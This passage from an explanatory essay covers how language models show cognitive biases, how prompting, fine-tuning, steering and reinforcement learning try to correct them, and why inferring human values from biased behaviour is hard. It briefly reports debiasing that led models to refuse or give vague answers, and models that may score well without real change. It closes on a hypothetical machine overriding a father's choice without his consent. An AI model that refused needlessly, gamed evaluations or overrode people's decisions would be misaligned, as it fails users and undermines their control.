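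Warnings greatly reduced response biases, raising a score for independence from the order of the options by 40.5 points. They also raised accuracy on the social questions by 5.9 points. They made almost no difference to presentation biases, and they made judgement biases worse, lowering accuracy by 4.4 points. A general warning to be objective may have backfired because, unlike a warning to ignore the order of a list, it doesn't specify what to do, such as which number to distrust or how far to move away from it.

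More specific instructions have mixed results. According to *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Lou and Sun (2026) found that stronger GPT models continued to anchor even when told to ignore the anchor. Kraishan told models to restate every number in the question before answering. This reduced anchoring in all five of his scenarios, but five are too few to rule out chance (p = 0.057). If the effect is real, it is surprising, because one might expect repeating a misleading number to strengthen its influence.

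When a model is biased towards a form of answer, such as "no", users can change the question instead. One method is to ask the question in two opposite ways and average the results, which cancels out the bias. Suppose a model says "yes" 30 per cent of the time when asked if it approves of leaving the call, and 10 per cent of the time when asked if it opposes leaving. Saying "no" to the second question counts as support for leaving, so the two questions give support of 30 and 90 per cent. The average is 60 per cent, so the model leans slightly towards leaving, although the first result alone suggests that it is against leaving.

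This doesn't remove every bias, as the hidden preference in GPT-5.6 Luna showed. Haonan Huang therefore also let models state their decisions in their own words, without listed options, and had a second model classify those decisions. In 97.5 per cent of 23,035 answers, classifiers from two developers both found a clear decision. They agreed on 99.3 per cent of the answers that both classified. The decisions also matched the models' ratings of the same actions on numerical scales fairly closely, with a median correlation of 0.87.

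The method requires an extra step and leaves the model unchanged. It would help someone who wants to know what a model recommends, but it does not correct a recommendation that is itself biased, such as a consistent preference for inaction.

### Self-revision and fine-tuning

A model can also check its own answer for a particular mistake and then rewrite it. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) applies to models five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. In one, the model identifies a stereotype and describes in concrete detail someone who contradicts it. Given a claim that women are too emotional to lead, for example, it might describe how Jacinda Ardern led New Zealand through several crises.

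The experiment used psychological methods, but it measured stereotypes about groups such as women or disabled people, not cognitive biases such as anchoring. It is useful here mainly because it compares ways to deliver a correction.

Raj and colleagues tested three ways of teaching the techniques to three models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters. They put a worked example in the prompt, fine-tuned the model on 500 examples mixed with 100 ordinary ones, or had the model revise its first answer by following the steps. When they compared these with 11 earlier methods, revision with fine-tuning and revision without it took the top two places on every model. Fine-tuning alone helped only modestly, perhaps because it has to change the model's first answer, with no revision afterwards.

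When Raj and colleagues trained a model on examples about gender, its bias on other subjects also fell, by up to 14.8 per cent. Performance on three reasoning tests mostly held up, whereas some earlier methods that reached equally low bias had sharply reduced accuracy. Raj and colleagues suggest that those methods had taught models to give vague answers or refuse, which avoids stereotypes but makes a model less useful.

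The paper also acknowledges that its models may have learned to write answers that score well without changing how they process information about people. Most of the tests used short, fixed formats, so it is unclear whether the improvement would last through a long conversation.

Fine-tuning can also make a cognitive bias worse, as it seems to have done in Llama's chatbot version but not in Centaur. The content of the fine-tuning data therefore matters at least as much as whether a model is fine-tuned.

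### Changing a model's internal activity

Fan Huang and colleagues tried to correct biases inside the model while it was running. They did this in four steps.

1. **Prompts.** They wrote pairs of prompts that were the same except that one encouraged a mental shortcut and the other warned against it.
2. **Recording.** They recorded the model's internal activity at the end of each prompt, as a long list of numbers for each of its 80 layers.
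3. **Direction.** They subtracted the average activity for the second kind of prompt from the average for the first. The result, v, is the direction in which the encouragement moved the model.
4. **Steering.** When the model later answered questions, they subtracted a multiple of v from its activity h in one layer:

new activity = h − α × v

A larger α makes the correction stronger. Before steering, the researchers tested whether the bias was detectable in the model's internal activity, using a simple classifier called a probe. Their first probes distinguished the two kinds of prompt more than 99 per cent of the time, but only one kind contained an instruction, and the probes were mostly detecting that. With instructions in both, average accuracy was still 97.8 per cent. However, the two instructions differed, so even the better probes may have detected that difference rather than the bias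 itself.

They steered Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, then measured how the models' scores changed on 25 other tests. The table gives the reduction in biased answers, averaged over the two models, and the change in Qwen's scores on the other tests.

| Bias | Reduction in biased answers | Change in Qwen's other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | 27.9% | −19.0 points |
| Presentation | 28.4% | −10.8 points |
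| Social | 29.7% | −0.3 points |
| Response | 26.0% | −1.1 points |

Llama lost less than one point on average. Qwen needed much stronger steering for judgement and presentation biases, which made it much less capable. Warnings, the other of the two easiest remedies to apply after training, failed to reduce these same biases.

The directions did not transfer between models. A probe trained on one model's activity was right 49.7 per cent of the time on the other's, no better than chance. Developers would therefore have to find new directions for every model, and outsiders can't use the method on models whose internal activity is private.

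Steering may work largely by disturbing whatever the model was about to do, rather than by removing a specific bias. Pushing the model's activity in a random direction also reduced bias, and the researchers' directions did only 1.6 per cent better. A direction meant for one kind of bias worked about as well on the others. The researchers also tried 93 combinations of layer and strength on 100 questions for each kind of bias. Choosing the best combination could make the improvement look larger than it would be on new questions.

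### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers would train a human-based model on answers it generates itself. The reward depends on whether an answer is correct, so the training need not favour an error just because many people make it. The clearest test would be to measure a model's biases before and after this training, with no other changes.

The nearest evidence comes from reasoning models, whose developers rely heavily on such rewards. Kraishan compared reasoning models with non-reasoning versions from the same developer. The average size of the bias, ignoring its direction, was 0.275 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.249 for DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model. The difference was too small to be reliable, and the same was true for the Claude, GPT and Qwen models. R1 also had other kinds of training, so this comparison tests the rewards only indirectly.

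Longer reasoning didn't reliably help either. Kraishan allowed the models up to 8,192 word fragments of reasoning, but at that limit Claude Haiku 4.5 used only about 620 on average and GPT-5.1 about 118. He found no reliable decline in bias as the amount of reasoning the models actually did increased. If models anchored because they stopped adjusting too soon, as Lieder and Griffiths say people do, more reasoning should have helped. The models may instead treat the anchor as a hint about the right answer, so they could still rely on it after reasoning for a long time.

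Other comparisons are more favourable to reasoning models. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested eight biases in many models. According to Kraishan, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B resisted framing better than most but showed no similar advantage on other biases. In a 2025 price-negotiation experiment by Takenami and colleagues, reasoning models showed less anchoring.

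These results may be uneven partly because rewards correct only the mistakes that lower a model's score during training. Mathematics problems seldom include a misleading, irrelevant number (an anchor), so a model can master mathematics without learning to ignore anchors. Developers could add problems that include them. For example, a program might generate a long list of prices, mention an unrelated number, and then ask for a quick estimate of the total. If the true total was £200 and the anchor pulled the estimate up to £260, the model would receive a smaller reward than for an estimate of £205.

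Training on these problems alone could teach the model to ignore every number that someone mentions. It would then score perfectly on tests of anchoring but miss useful information, such as a reliable estimate from an expert. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* makes a similar point and suggests judging a bias by how well it performs in the world. The training problems would need to include reliable numbers as well as random ones, so that the model had to learn to tell them apart.

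Moral dilemmas are harder because no program can check whether leaving the call was right. A program can only check whether a model's answers to mirrored questions agree. Rewarding agreement might remove the yes–no bias, but a model that recommended doing nothing in every dilemma would also earn the full reward.

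## Can a bias be told apart from a value?

When no program can check whether a recommendation is right, a developer might have the system learn what its users want and recommend that. But people's choices reflect their mistakes as well as their wishes. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman give the example of someone who smokes every day, regrets it and wishes to quit. A program could predict this person's smoking perfectly and still be wrong about what they value.

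### Many wishes fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a combination of two things. A reward function R gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p turns that reward into behaviour, π:

p(R) = π

The planner contains all the person's good reasoning and all their biases. A learner observes only π and must infer p and R from it. To make this as easy as they can, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

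Even then, any reward function could be the right one, because some planner would always turn it into the observed behaviour. Three combinations of planner and reward function fit any behaviour at all.

| Planner | Reward | What this implies about the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever the smoker does, 0 for anything else | The smoker wants every cigarette and never makes a mistake |
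| Perverse: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever the smoker does, 0 for anything else | The smoker hates every cigarette and always chooses the worst option |
| Indifferent: behaves the same way whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The smoker wants nothing and acts from pure habit |

A sensible account, in which the smoker wants to quit but gives in to cravings, fits the behaviour equally well. All four accounts predict the same smoking, but what a helpful machine should do depends on which one is true. It should supply more cigarettes on the perfect account and help the smoker quit on the sensible one. On the perverse account, it should stop the smoker from doing anything they would normally do.

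### Why the simplest explanation is no help

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output.

Suppose the shortest program for the smoker's behaviour is 1,000,000 bits long. No combination of planner and reward can be much shorter, because adding a short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", would turn it into a program for the behaviour. But the three strange combinations are only slightly longer than the shortest program. The perfect planner's reward, for example, needs only the program for the behaviour and a rule that gives 1 for following it. If the additions take 200 bits, the total is 1,000,200 bits.

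The sensible account must also specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. Suppose this brings its total to 1,005,000 bits. A learner that halves a theory's probability for every extra bit would then rate the sensible account 2⁴⁸⁰⁰ times less likely than the strange ones.

Choosing the simplest explanation also fails to separate a reward from its opposite. If the sensible reward is reversed and the planner pursues the reverse of whatever reward it receives, the behaviour stays the same and the code is only slightly longer. A learner could therefore infer that the smoker wants to stay addicted and is bad at achieving it.

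These results depend on the programming language. In a language designed to represent the sensible account by the single digit 0, that account would be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which operations such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number are short. Adding a penalty for slow programs doesn't remove the problem.

They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible account is more complex than the strange ones. One of their reasons is that a full account of human bias has to include many details, such as why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Another is that nobody has found a simple way to work out people's real wishes from their behaviour, despite a very long search. If the conjecture is false, the sensible account is about as simple as the strange ones, and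 we still can't identify it by its simplicity.

### The assumptions people share

People often agree about when someone has made a mistake, although the same theorem applies to their judgments. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how well they pursue it. They call these normative assumptions, because observation alone can't supply them, and they hope a few will be enough for a learner to work out the rest from data.

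Even modest assumptions rule out many accounts of how people choose. The perverse planner is wrong if people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, and the indifferent planner is wrong if they want anything at all. The perfect planner is harder to exclude, but a learner could assume that a choice was probably a mistake if people regret it and pay to avoid repeating it. Gorman and Armstrong's proposal to train AI on data in which preferences are labelled as such also depends on assumptions like these, which come from whoever labels the data.

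Knowing how a person reached a decision can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want to win money and think, from the cards, that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, from his confidence, that his hand is better. These opposite wishes lead to the same move. An observer could tell which wish she had if they could see whether she was judging her chances from the cards or from Bob's confidence. But they would first have to know which activity in Alice's brain represented the cards and which represented Bob, and current brain decoders are far from being able to show this.

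### Six now or ten later

Evans and colleagues built a bias into their learner. People often give less weight to a reward the longer they have to wait for it, and a common model, hyperbolic discounting, divides the reward's value by one plus the delay. For example, a person might have to choose between a reward of 6 and a reward of 10 that arrives one step later.

| Steps until the smaller reward | Present value of 6 | Present value of 10 |
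|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6/4 = 1.5 | 10/5 = 2 |
| 2 | 6/3 = 2 | 10/4 = 2.5 |
| 1 | 6/2 = 3 | 10/3 = 3.3 |
| 0 | 6/1 = 6 | 10/2 = 5 |

A person who discounts like this plans to wait for the 10, then takes the 6 once it is available. Exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward's value by the same fraction for every step of delay, never produces such a reversal. If the fraction is a half, the smaller reward is worth more both when it is available now (6 against 5) and when it is three steps away (0.75 against 0.625).

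In one of Evans and colleagues' examples, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Suppose the doughnut is worth 6 to her and the café, one step further on, is worth an unknown amount x. Suppose also that she discounts hyperbolically, dividing each value by one plus the number of steps to it. She chose the café when the doughnut was three steps away, so x/5 must be more than 6/4, which makes x more than 7.5. At the shop door she chose the doughnut, so x/2 must be less than 6, which makes x less than 12. A learner that allows for this discounting therefore infers that she prefers the café, but not by enough to resist a doughnut in front of her.

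A learner that assumes she is consistent can't find any value of x that explains both choices, so it has to treat one of them as a random slip. If she usually ends up in the doughnut shop, it will conclude that she prefers doughnuts.

Evans and colleagues' program calculates the probability of many combinations of preferences, false beliefs, discounting and random error. They tested it on three outings in which a person ate at the doughnut shop twice and the café once. On the café trip, the person took a longer route that avoided the doughnut shop. The program gave a 59 per cent probability to a preference for the café, while a version that assumed the person was consistent inferred a preference for doughnuts.

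Of 50 people who saw the same outings, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café. The paper gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points, but the usual formula for 50 yes-or-no answers gives about 14, so people in general could easily be evenly split. The result is better evidence that people don't simply count meals, since most would then have answered "doughnuts".

People's explanations also depended on what else they knew. In another experiment, 120 people who had seen the person choose the café on earlier outings rated temptation, or the effort to avoid it, as the best explanation of a later trip. People without this background more often suggested an ordinary preference or a false belief, such as not knowing that a closer doughnut shop was open.

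These comparisons test whether the program's conclusions match people's judgements, and people may be wrong about what someone wants. Evans and colleagues recognise this and call for other ways to evaluate such programs. Their program also treats the undiscounted value of a meal as the real preference, so it gives priority to what Alice wanted at the start of her walk over what she wanted at the shop door. Most people would do the same about smoking, but a doughnut on the way to lunch is less obviously a mistake. In a later interview, Evans described someone who promises to clean the house but goes to a party instead, and asked whether this was a bias or the person's "value of living for the moment" (Davey, 2018, *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*).

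### Learning the biases from data

A program that looks for one known bias will miss others, and psychologists have probably not discovered them all. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues therefore tried to learn the whole planner from data. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline, having underestimated the work. A learner that looked only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

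Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, Shah and colleagues had to make some assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is fairly competent or that the learner knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks.

They tested the idea on 12 simulated people, who moved around grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some were short-sighted, easily tempted, overconfident or underconfident, and half also made random errors. A neural network learned to imitate how each one planned. The researchers then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the observed behaviour, and measured how well a perfect planner would do by pursuing those rewards.

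| What the learner assumed | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The person is perfectly rational | 67% |
| The person is rational apart from random errors | 80% |
| The person's goals are known in some tasks | 90% |
| The person is fairly competent | 86% |
| Only that the person plans in the same way on similar tasks | 3% |

The last result shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. The learner that did not assume competence inferred almost worthless rewards, although it was better at predicting behaviour. When the walls of the grid moved, it correctly predicted 72 per cent of the perfectly rational person's actions, compared with 64 per cent for the learner that assumed competence.

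Learning the planner also made the calculations less exact. For the perfectly rational person, learned planners achieved about 87 per cent of the maximum reward, while an exact mathematical model of rational planning achieved 98 per cent. The exact model also did better with all the biased people who made no random errors, but with two of those who did, it achieved less than 10 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, AI would need some built-in knowledge of human biases as well as data. Neural networks have improved greatly since 2019, so learned planners should now be more exact, but they still need assumptions about how behaviour relates to wishes.

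### When mistakes reveal more

In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan found that biases can make a person's wishes easier to infer. In one of their simulations, a learner has to work out how much a driver merging into traffic values speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead behaves much the same however much they value speed, but one who plans only three steps ahead tries to overtake if they value speed enough, and otherwise merges.

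The learner began with four equally likely possibilities for what the driver wanted, an uncertainty of 1.386 nats (the natural logarithm of 4). Watching the short-sighted driver removed 0.696 nats, about half of this uncertainty, while watching the far-sighted driver removed only 0.004 nats.

Random errors can also reveal how strong a preference is. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and never makes a mistake always chooses tea, whether the preference is slight or strong. But in a standard model of noisy choice, the odds of choosing tea are exp(d), where d is how much more the person values it. They would choose tea 73 per cent of the time if d were 1 and 95 per cent of the time if it were 3.

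Chan and colleagues also tested eight kinds of irrationality in small, randomly generated environments. With enough data, seven of them were, at some strength, more informative than perfect rationality. The exception was a model of how people perceive gains and losses.

The learner gained this information only if it modelled the bias correctly. When it modelled a biased person as rational apart from random errors, its conclusions could be worse than its initial guess. Modelling the right kind of bias, even at the wrong strength, often avoided most of the damage.

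All the people in these experiments were simulated, because testing a learner on real people would require knowing what they wanted. Researchers anywhere in the field would have to infer this from what the people did or said, and any mistake in their assumptions about bias could affect that inference too.

### How wrong the model of people can be

According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the standard models of people used to infer their preferences are wrong in most applications. How much this matters depends on whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred preferences.

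They don't always. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a tiny error in the model of a person can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. But their proof relies on a contrived case, in which the person departs from the model at exactly the actions the learner observes. Under a further condition, they proved that

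average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D is the average divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions. The constant c is larger when the probability of an action changes more sharply with the reward. Halving D halves the limit, so better models of people give a better guarantee. The condition is roughly that making chocolate more rewarding never makes someone who already prefers it switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation problem can violate this condition.

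The researchers also recorded ten people playing a video game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the pad's position from a program trained to imitate the players. Its estimates were poor when it modelled the players as near-perfect pilots, and improved as the model became more like the real players. The researchers could check the answer because they knew where the pad was. They also assumed that a correct model of a person would lead to a single correct reward.

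Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that this assumption can fail for people who discount hyperbolically. In their example, joining a gym costs 1, exercising one step later costs 16, and the benefits one step after that are worth 30. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. After joining, exercise is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home without exercising, and someone who foresees this doesn't join at all.

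Suppose an adviser sees a person who never joins and knows exactly how that person discounts. The person would behave this way whether the benefits were worth 30 or 10. If they are worth 30, the total without discounting is 13, and the adviser should help the person to exercise. If they are worth 10, the total is −7, and the person is right to stay at home.

Skalse and Abate's proof covers a learner with much more information. It is given the person's bias and exactly how often the person would make each choice in every situation in one environment. Even so, in nearly every environment, different rewards can produce identical behaviour in the biased person but call for different choices from someone who discounts consistently. Knowing a bias perfectly may therefore not be enough to work out what a person would do without it. The proof concerns only a single environment with a fixed maximum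 number of steps. Earlier research on people who discount consistently found that combining observations from several environments can reduce the ambiguity.

### When calling something a bias is a moral claim

An adviser can also learn more by asking people. This works well for framing effects, since most people would readily accept the correction, as in Yudkowsky's short-distance extrapolations. But people stand by some behaviour that a developer might want to correct.

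For example, suppose a mother has £1,000, which would do 10 units of good if she spent it on her son and 50 if she gave it to a charity for other children. She spends it on her son. Her choice alone doesn't show whether she reasons well and values his welfare more than five times as much as a stranger's, or whether she values all children equally and her affection distorts her judgement.

A utilitarian who thinks everyone's welfare counts equally might call a mother's preference for her son over strangers a bias. Many other people think parents owe their children more than they owe strangers, and that a mother who lacked this preference would be a worse mother. Logic and probability theory can't settle this, because they don't specify how much a son should count. The answer may also depend on her role. If she were a judge hearing her son's case, almost everyone would want her to set the same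 preference aside.

Judging harmful acts worse than harmful omissions raises the same problem. The term "omission bias", which Cheung and colleagues applied to chatbots, implies a mistake. A father might refuse a vaccine that kills 4 in every 100,000 children but prevents a disease that would kill 10. If he thinks all deaths are equally bad, he has made a mistake. But if he thinks a death he causes is more than 2.5 times as bad as one he fails to prevent, his refusal follows from his values, because 4 × 2.5 = 10.

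Many people would want an adviser to talk the father out of it. But most people also think a surgeon must not kill one healthy patient to save five others with that patient's organs, and a common explanation is that killing is worse than letting someone die. If developers removed this distinction from an AI's model of human values, the AI could conclude that people, once free of bias, would want the surgeon to operate. A developer could decide that the distinction applies to the surgeon but not to the father. That may be correct, but it is a moral judgement, and the developer could not get it from more data about what fathers and surgeons do.

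People don't always give a stable answer when asked for their own view. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and that the order of questions can change what people say about their values. In a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

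A wrong label could have serious consequences if the system can act on it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine that pursued an irrational person's inferred wishes as effectively as possible would take control away from that person. If it classed the father's refusal as a bias, it would have a reason to get the child vaccinated without his consent. An adviser that could only give him the numbers, explain the argument about acts and omissions, and leave the decision to him would do less harm if the label was wrong, though the child would bear the risk of his decision if the label was right.
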